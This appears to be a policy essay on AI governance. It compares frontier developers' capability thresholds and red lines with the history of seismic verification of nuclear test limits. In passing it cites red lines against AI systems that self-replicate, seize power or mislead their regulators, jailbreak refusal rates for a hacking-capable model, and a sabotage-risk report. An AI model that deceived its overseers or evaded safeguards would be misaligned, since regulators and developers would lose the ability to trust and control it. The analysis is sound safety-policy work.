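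A convenor cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. If a convenor carries promises from one company to another ("we'll wait if they will"), a court can treat the separate conversations as a single conspiracy. A 2004 law gives some protection to formal standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. A convenor also cannot compel anyone to attend or to keep a promise. A convenor would be most useful for running the AI equivalent of the chemical trial inspections, in which companies, evaluators and officials find out what an inspector needs to see before anyone writes the rules.

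### Who would benefit from the rules

Critics say the leading developers want rules because rules would protect them. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply, so new ones would never get started. The economist George Stigler argued more generally, half a century ago, that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

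The critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore has a valuable customer to lose. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work while doing other significant business with the developer. The size of the payment is uncertain. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, while Tom's Guide says that each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety.

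The same magazine suspects that METR is too close to Anthropic because, by its account, a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works there. METR's record counts against this suspicion. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Among other things, it criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey the company had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

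Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice if the delay would not have happened anyway, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have.

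Some of his proposals could still favour the leading companies. He suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The company with the best model would give up the most research time, but if its rivals had to wait as well, they might find it harder to catch up. Critics on the left say the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

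Keeping companies out of the drafting would not solve the problem, because they know the most about their models. Chemical companies also had an interest in high tonnage thresholds, and governments still let them comment on the draft. But diplomats decided the final text, and governments had their own chemists who could challenge a threshold that suited the companies. Governments have fewer people who can do this for AI, so developers can more easily choose tests that suit them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real decisions.

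## How seismologists made a limit on nuclear tests measurable

When American and Soviet diplomats began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests in the late 1950s, nobody knew how well one country could detect an underground explosion in another. By 1988 each country had let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Seismologists did most of the work in between, some for governments and some for universities. In 1986 a private environmental group arranged measurements that the two governments had not arranged.

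The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). A seismometer in another country records only how much the ground shakes. Seismologists turn the shaking into a magnitude, as they do for earthquakes. They then estimate the yield from the magnitude, and most of the arguments were about this step.

### The Geneva experts

In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev first refused, saying a test ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Governments chose the delegates, so the channel was not fully unofficial, but the delegates had no power to agree to a ban. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a single Western team faced four delegations from the Soviet bloc.

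The two governments expected different things from the meeting. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces this to a letter in which Eisenhower called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. The Soviets thought he meant that a ban was coming and the experts would settle the details, while the Americans expected the experts to find out whether a ban was feasible. Moscow sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, and the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

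The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, and only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so at some stations the ground should drop first. Western delegates pointed out that a government could fake these readings at its own stations by switching a few wires.

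The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations for underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

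Both sides recommended a system like Penney's. The size of the network they chose also determined how small a test they could hope to detect. But unidentified events would still need inspecting, and the Soviets estimated 20 of these a year and the Americans 100. The West wanted an inspection after every one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

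### New data from Nevada

In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the network would not work as well as the experts had thought. The United States had carried out eight more underground explosions in October, two of which produced useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded that explosions made weaker waves than they had assumed. Weaker waves make an explosion look like a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common, so there would be perhaps ten to fifteen times as many confusing events. The network would reliably identify tests only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five.

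Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that the true number turned out to be about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated the network designed in 1958 and used a poor conversion between yield and magnitude. If governments had built that network, it would have worked far better than its designers promised. Data from two new explosions had moved the official estimate further from the truth, although it was reasonable to take them seriously when there had been only one explosion before.

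The Soviets at first refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the type the conference had specified. Their later objections were stronger. Few of the stations had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and the Americans had averaged in readings from a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Including those readings made the explosions look smaller. A joint working group argued about these points in late 1959 but could not agree on a statement, so each delegation wrote its own.

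At the same meeting, the Americans presented a theory by Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, about how to cheat. A country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which Latter thought might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. But a monitoring system is not much use unless someone has tried to work out how to defeat it. By the late 1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a cavity would weaken low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70 and high-frequency waves by a factor of seven to ten. It did not think a country could hide a test above ten kilotons this way.

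### The same number for different rock

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted that figure in March, but it also wanted both sides to stop smaller tests for the time being. American experts thought magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at what became the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan. The same magnitude limit would therefore have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union.

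The difference comes from the rock. Deep under Nevada, it is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. Under eastern Kazakhstan, it is cold and solid, so it transmits seismic waves strongly.

The Soviets had evidence of this in 1960. In March they exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kyrgyzstan and reported that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. They were probably right, but Latter did not accept the claim because they had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, note that few details of this and two similar explosions came out until the 1990s. The secret data could have helped the Soviets later, when Washington accused them of cheating.

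The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. The dispute did at least lead to better science, because the US government raised funding for pure seismology from about $0.7 million a year before 1960 to roughly the $18 million a year that a panel of scientists had recommended. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a full ban as well as the US government had wanted in 1963. There was still no full ban, so poor measurement cannot have been the only obstacle.

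### Working out the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. This was a limit on yield, so it avoided the problem with magnitude 4.75, but each country still had to work out the other's yields from magnitudes. Seismologists use the formula

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The number *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site, and *b* describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield. Seismologists estimate both from explosions whose yields they know. To find an unknown yield, they turn the formula around:

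Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

Khalturin and colleagues give 4.45 and 0.75 for eastern Kazakhstan, and 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada. Both pairs apply to explosions in hard or water-saturated rock that transmits the energy well. Suppose American seismometers record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. The last two rows of the table subtract a correction from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

| Formula | (m − a)/b | Estimated yield |
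|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan | 2.20 | 158 kilotons |
| Nevada, no correction | 2.69 | 491 kilotons |
| Nevada, after subtracting 0.2 | 2.44 | 278 kilotons |
| Nevada, after subtracting 0.4 | 2.20 | 158 kilotons |

The right formula puts the test's yield close to the limit, while the Nevada formula puts it at more than three times the limit. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) quotes a different Nevada formula that gives about 390 kilotons, which would still look like flagrant cheating.

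The US government made a version of this mistake. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that studies within the Defense Department in the early 1970s showed the difference between the sites, but the government did not accept it until 1977. The government then chose a correction of 0.2 without explaining why, although the evidence supported at least 0.4. The Reagan administration later reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

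Evernden and Marsh checked the correction using Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. The magnitudes above come from P-waves, which travel deep through the Earth. Rayleigh waves lose about the same amount of energy in both regions, so yields estimated from them need no correction. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times the Rayleigh-wave yields. A correction of 0.45 made the two sets of yields agree for Semipalatinsk.

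Even then, a few large tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh expected that the rock or small errors in the formulas would explain this, but they had not shown it. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also found no evidence of cheating, which gives their case some support. Livermore designed nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to make a limit on testing look good.

### What a factor of two does to an honest test

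Even the right formula leaves random error. In the 1980s American officials usually described their yield estimates as accurate to a factor of two. As the Office of Technology Assessment explains, this means the true yield is between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

For a Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, the estimate would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons about 95% of the time, and about half the time it would be above 150. If the errors in the logarithm of the yield follow a bell curve, roughly one estimate in five would be above 200. After ten such tests, there is about a 90% chance that at least one would be estimated at more than 200 kilotons, even though none exceeded the limit.

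The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When seismologists measured American tests in the same way, about as many had estimated yields above it. This was a useful check because the US government knew the true yields of its own tests.

Random error in yield estimates is of limited help to a country that wants to cheat. A 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in forty of being estimated below the 150-kiloton limit, and the country could not know in advance whether the error would make the estimate too low or too high. Each further violation would make it more likely that at least one estimate was too high to explain as error.

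Seismologists can reduce random error by combining methods. Three independent methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could reach a factor of about 1.3 by adding calibration, as they already did in Nevada. At that accuracy, only about one in sixty estimates of a 150-kiloton test would exceed 200 kilotons.

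But averaging more readings does not correct an error in the formula. Applying the Nevada formula to readings from a thousand seismometers would still put the magnitude 6.1 test at about 490 kilotons. The most direct way to correct the formula was to measure an explosion of known yield on Soviet ground.

Under the 1974 treaty, each side would give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area after ratification. But the US Senate did not approve the treaty, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. This delayed the exchange of data that might have reduced those doubts. The Senate had some reason for concern, since the treaty gave the Americans no independent way to check the yields that Moscow reported.

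### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the two organisations would set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. A team from three American universities had the first Soviet station running by 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

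NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1985 and wanted the United States to stop too. Velikhov, the physicist who led the Soviet side, had official approval, and the party instructed the propaganda department in writing to promote the project and publish an interview with him in *Pravda*. These motives are a reason to be careful with the participants' claims about a test ban, but other seismologists could check the recordings themselves.

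The stations could be useful even if no bomb went off. Evernden and Marsh wrote that the ideal way to measure the difference between the sites was to record waves from distant earthquakes at or near the Soviet site. Rock that transmits outgoing waves well also transmits incoming waves well, so the Americans could learn about the rock without learning anything about Soviet weapons.

In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions to calibrate the area. Khalturin and colleagues list two nine-ton explosions, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and a 20-ton explosion with a magnitude of only 2.7. The 20-ton explosion had blown out of the ground, which probably explains its weak signal. One station recorded a clear signal from a chemical explosion of about ten tons 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of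 New Zealand arrived at the same time.

American officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the equipment sites in Nevada because the scientists did not represent their government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Yet the project's private status had helped the American scientists get into Kazakhstan.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that experts still disagreed about whether results from the recordings near the test site would apply to the rest of the Soviet Union, so it remained unclear how well seismologists could monitor a full ban. This disagreement mattered less for the 150-kiloton limit, because the large Soviet tests Washington complained about took place at Semipalatinsk.

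### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX, while Moscow preferred seismology. In CORRTEX, technicians drill a second hole beside the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how fast the cable gets shorter. The technicians can then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock, to within a factor of about 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But foreigners have to be at the test site every time, and the method cannot detect a secret test elsewhere.

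In December 1987 the governments agreed to try both. Each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The explosions took place in Nevada in August 1988 and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

Sykes and Ekstrom reported in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* that the seismic estimate for the Soviet explosion was 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They saw this as support for earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. Their estimate was good to a factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, or about 1.6 at the usual 95%, and one match does not prove that seismology is extremely accurate. But the estimate was accurate enough to show that the Nevada formula was wrong for Kazakhstan, since that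 formula would have put the same explosion at around 360 kilotons.

The governments then negotiated detailed rules for verification, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, sixteen years after it was signed. Better measurement had made the treaty's limit easier to approve, but van der Vink and Paine add that the Bush administration wanted an indefinite period of experience with the treaty before considering any further limits on testing.

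### Practising for a full ban

A slower project prepared for a ban on all tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members came from governments, to work out how countries could share seismic data. It held three trials. In 1984 the participants mainly exchanged figures read off their recordings, such as each wave's arrival time. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings as well, so others could check the figures. From 1995 they ran a prototype of a permanent system with a single international data centre.

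For much of this time, governments were not negotiating a full ban. When they agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could build on a partly existing network. The treaty provides for 50 main seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 main stations alone to detect smaller events than experts in 1960 thought 170 stations could. The treaty has still not entered into force, so again the ability to measure tests came before the political support needed to limit them.

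### Where the parallel with AI fails

Some of this history is useful for AI. Hatz argues that a comparison with nuclear weapons can help even where the two technologies differ, by showing which policies won't carry over. The magnitude 4.75 episode is a warning. Two governments could agree that no company may release a model that scores above 60 on some test, but the limit would be stricter in the country whose testers tried harder.

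The seismologists, however, were measuring a physical quantity. If two of them calculated different yields for the same explosion, at least one was wrong. Two laboratories testing the same AI model can get different results without either making a mistake, because they chose different novices or tasks. AI experts therefore need to agree on what they are measuring before they can agree on how large the error is.

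An explosion also produces ground motion that can be measured in other countries, which a model running in a data centre does not. Many of the works in Hatz's review cite the difficulty of monitoring software as a major difference between AI and nuclear materials. In one of the more hopeful works, Baker argues that verification could become manageable if governments concentrate on physical inputs such as chips. That may be right, but counting chips, like California's computing threshold, does not measure what a model can do.

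Sharing data was also relatively safe for the seismologists. The Soviet Union could reveal the yield of one explosion and let Americans study the surrounding rock without explaining how to build the bomb. AI testers often cannot share their methods as safely. Hatz cites Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

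The rock near Semipalatinsk also changed little between 1960 and 1988, so a formula based on measurements of it stayed useful. The seismologists needed about thirty years to get the formula right and persuade both governments. AI developers release new models every few months, and several authors in Hatz's review warn that institutions may not keep up. The review also notes that there is no international agreement on how dangerous AI is, whereas after Hiroshima nobody had to be persuaded that nuclear weapons were dangerous.

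Calibration is probably the hardest part to copy. In 1988 the two countries could compare the seismic estimate with a separate measurement taken beside the bomb. Nobody has an AI model whose danger is known independently of the evaluations. Controlled trials with novices come closest, but they leave out the real pathogen and the person who wants to use it. A full comparison would require measuring the harm a model does after release, which is the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

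## Agreeing on capability thresholds

AI developers have no shared unit for measuring capability. Each writes its own thresholds, so a model that reaches the top level at one company might reach only a lower level at another. American and Soviet seismologists disagreed for years about the size of Soviet explosions, but they meant the same thing by a kiloton. An unofficial group could help AI developers by working out exactly where their definitions differ, even if it never settled how much danger is acceptable.

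### The parts of a threshold

A usable threshold has seven parts, which the table lists for the level OpenAI calls High in biology and chemistry. The definitions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the test comes from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model.

| Part | OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry |
|---|---|
| Harm feared | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
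| Ability | Giving someone with a basic technical background the help they need to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Indicator | Test scores, such as more than 36.4% on questions about laboratory mistakes |
| Test conditions | A version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available |
| Safety margin | No fixed figure, but OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on the model's ability |
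| Response | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight from a board committee |

Much of the guesswork is in inferring the ability from the indicator. OpenAI can't let novices try to make a real weapon, so it uses substitute tests. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures from their own laboratories, introduced mistakes and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI put the questions to 12 experts and set its mark at the 80th percentile, which is close to the third-best expert's score. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. So it diagnoses written mistakes better than most specialists, but a beginner with its help might still fail in the laboratory. Choosing another 12 experts or the 50th percentile would have produced a different mark, and it would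 be hard to call either choice wrong.

The safety margin allows for a model improving between tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold, measured in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, the illustrative figure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It then grows threefold in six months, so a company that tests twice a year would test a model again before it used up the buffer. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and a model could cross the threshold between tests.

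Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It now argues case by case that a model is far enough from a threshold.

OpenAI leaves a safety margin by acting before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. It tightened security and paused internal uses of the model that did not meet the new controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

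But companies can respond to doubt in different ways. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published an extra report on the risk of sabotage. An agreement would therefore have to specify whether safeguards begin when a company thinks a model has crossed the threshold or when the company can no longer show that the model hasn't.

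### Four frameworks on chemical and biological weapons

Four frameworks can be applied to the earlier example of a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen. Two are OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The third, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version), defines "critical capability levels", including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025 and offer to other developers, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable outcomes.

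| Framework and level | Who gets help | With what | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release; stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new biological one without people | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
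| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, say, a science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve current safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, without a world-leading specialist | Safeguards at least as strong, over more uses; advice to policy-makers |
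| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Adding severe expected harm in set scenarios | Google must judge its mitigations adequate before release |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, yellow line | Depends on the scenario | Early signs of an intolerable outcome | Stronger mitigations; controlled deployment |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, red line | Depends on the scenario | An intolerable outcome | Suspend development, deployment or both |

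The levels look similar, but it isn't hard to think of models they would class differently.

OpenAI would class a model as High if it could guide a science graduate through making a known toxin but couldn't help spread it, because OpenAI's definition requires only help with creating the threat. Anthropic's wording also requires help with deploying the weapon, so on a literal reading the same model stays below CB-1.

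A second model might be useless to beginners but save a small, funded laboratory months of work on a known pathogen. It could reach Google's level, which includes groups with medium resources. It would not reach OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1, which concern people with basic training. It would also not reach the levels above those two, which concern new pathogens.

The thresholds differ most for a model that, connected to laboratory robots, could make a known and regulated virus without human intervention. OpenAI would call this Critical and halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic reserves its higher threshold for new weapons, so the model would reach only CB-1, and the company would plan to keep or improve its existing safeguards.

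Google's level depends on expected harm, which combines how much a model helps with how many people would try to use it to cause harm and how often they would succeed. Two analysts could agree about a model's ability and still class it differently because one thinks there are more terrorists. The Chinese framework also considers the setting in which people use the model and the source of the threat, as well as the ability that makes the harm possible, so the same model could be in a different zone if only vetted researchers had access.

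The frameworks also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is sensible because if each new model were compared with those already on the market, every company could truthfully report that its own model added very little, while the total danger kept growing.

### Where GPT-6 Astra would fall

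Astra's level in biology and chemistry is High, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. To look for signs of the Critical level, OpenAI used four main proxy tests, including predicting how mutations change a protein's function and which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four, with 0.40 against a cutoff of 0.60 on the protein test. OpenAI acknowledged that three of the cutoffs were difficult to set, and it surveyed 14 outside experts to help choose them.

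Astra would probably cross Anthropic's CB-1 too. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview likely crossed it, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time. It is harder to say whether Astra would reach CB-2, because OpenAI's substitutes test whether a model can predict experimental results, while CB-2 depends on whether a team could manage without a leading specialist from design to release. Low scores on prediction are reassuring, but they do not show whether a team could do that.

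Applying Google's level would require estimating how many groups might misuse the model, which test scores don't measure. Under the Chinese framework, Astra would probably be at least in the yellow zone. When Shanghai AI Lab tested leading models in 2025, it could not rule out that most were already in that zone for biological and chemical risks, and those models were much weaker than Astra.

So the four frameworks agree reasonably well that Astra needs safeguards in this area, but they disagree about whether it needs them in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. That made it OpenAI's first Critical model. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the same model's hacking ability would not have triggered anything in that policy,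 although Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability.

The response to a Critical rating was also milder than an outsider might expect. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's training and delayed its release, then launched the model two days after announcing the rating, with the advanced hacking functions limited to a small group of testers. This is consistent with the framework if the safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI judged that for itself. A Chinese official who read only the word "Critical" would probably have guessed that the model had not been released.

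### Counting computing power instead

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by counting the computing operations used in training. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The thousandfold difference between the order's two thresholds shows that computing power is only a loose measure of danger, since a specialised biology model can be dangerous even if it is small.

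These figures also become outdated. In Anthropic's illustration, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's figure and barely above the EU's, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both. Developers also keep enlarging their training runs, so the laws cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

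Developers have also found ways to improve models without much extra training. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, could unlock abilities with less training than before.

Legislators could lower the computing-power thresholds every year, but they would be guessing at the right level. Computing power is more useful for deciding when to test. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or developers had spent six months improving a model after training. Rival governments could agree to test models at a similar trigger without accepting that every large model is dangerous.

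### Outright prohibitions

A red line seems simpler than a threshold because it needs no list of safeguards. The Chinese and Western scientists of the IDAIS dialogues proposed five in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy itself or build a better version unless people have expressly agreed and helped;
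- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

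The line on weapons includes the word "substantially", so it still needs a threshold for how much help is substantial. The statement does not set one, though its signatories wanted scientists to develop ways of applying the lines before any model came close to crossing them.

Whether Astra crosses the cyberattack line depends on how the line is worded, in particular on what counts as a "system" and how often it may fail. The line prohibits an ability, and a model that can attack well-protected systems unaided almost certainly has it. OpenAI could answer that the "system" includes everything it has built around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and that this whole system can't carry out such attacks. It would then have to show that the filters work reliably. In one set of tests, the model itself refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its limits on hacking,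 and OpenAI relies on further safeguards to catch the rest.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is more permissive. One of its example red lines would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking functions, so it could reasonably claim to have complied. Astra may therefore cross a red line in one document but not the other, even though the two share signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

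More than 300 prominent people signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton; and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but no leading American developer did. The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, so the signatures are evidence of support for having red lines, but not for any specific one. The organisers expect scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together, which is a job for unofficial channels.

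The call was for governments to reach an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In early December there was no public sign of one, and governments were very unlikely to produce one in the remaining weeks. The closest agreements are the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons and the two presidents' spoken agreement in Shenzhen on military decisions, both of which concern how people use AI rather than what a model can do.

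Limits on use are easier to agree on, but they can have no force. The organisers list a ban on mass surveillance as adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, but the UNESCO text is a non-binding recommendation.

Red lines still have an advantage over thresholds because a ban leaves less to a company's judgement. A company can satisfy a threshold with safeguards that it designs and approves itself. Red lines probably work best for a few things that no government wants and that experts can define fairly precisely, such as letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon.

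### When a developer rewrites its own threshold

The best reason to doubt company thresholds is that companies can change them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

The February 2026 version made the biggest change. Anthropic had built the policy on what it called "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain ability. The May 2025 version allowed it to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The February version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do the latter alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

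That argument is plausible, and OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to admit the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully grown. Anthropic still plans to protect against known weapons whatever its competitors do. But a promise that depends on what competitors do is a poor basis for an agreement with a foreign government, which would want to know what the company will do when the promise becomes hard to keep.

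Smaller edits can matter as much. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up such a team without replacing the specialist could have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

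In July Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the speed of AI progress. A large speedup from AI tools would not by itself cross the threshold if other causes slowed progress by as much, because overall progress would not have doubled. Anthropic explained the revision and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define.

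Forbidding changes would be a mistake. Nobody could have written a good threshold for these models in 2023, and Anthropic has tightened its policy as well, for instance by letting the trust that oversees the company demand outside reviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for updating its lists, which its members used in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents. Unlike with Anthropic's policy, all the members had to accept the change.

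Companies could do something similar voluntarily. Before a new wording took effect, a developer could classify its last few models under both the old and new text and publish the results. If every model stayed at the same level, outsiders would have some reason to believe that the change was only a clarification.

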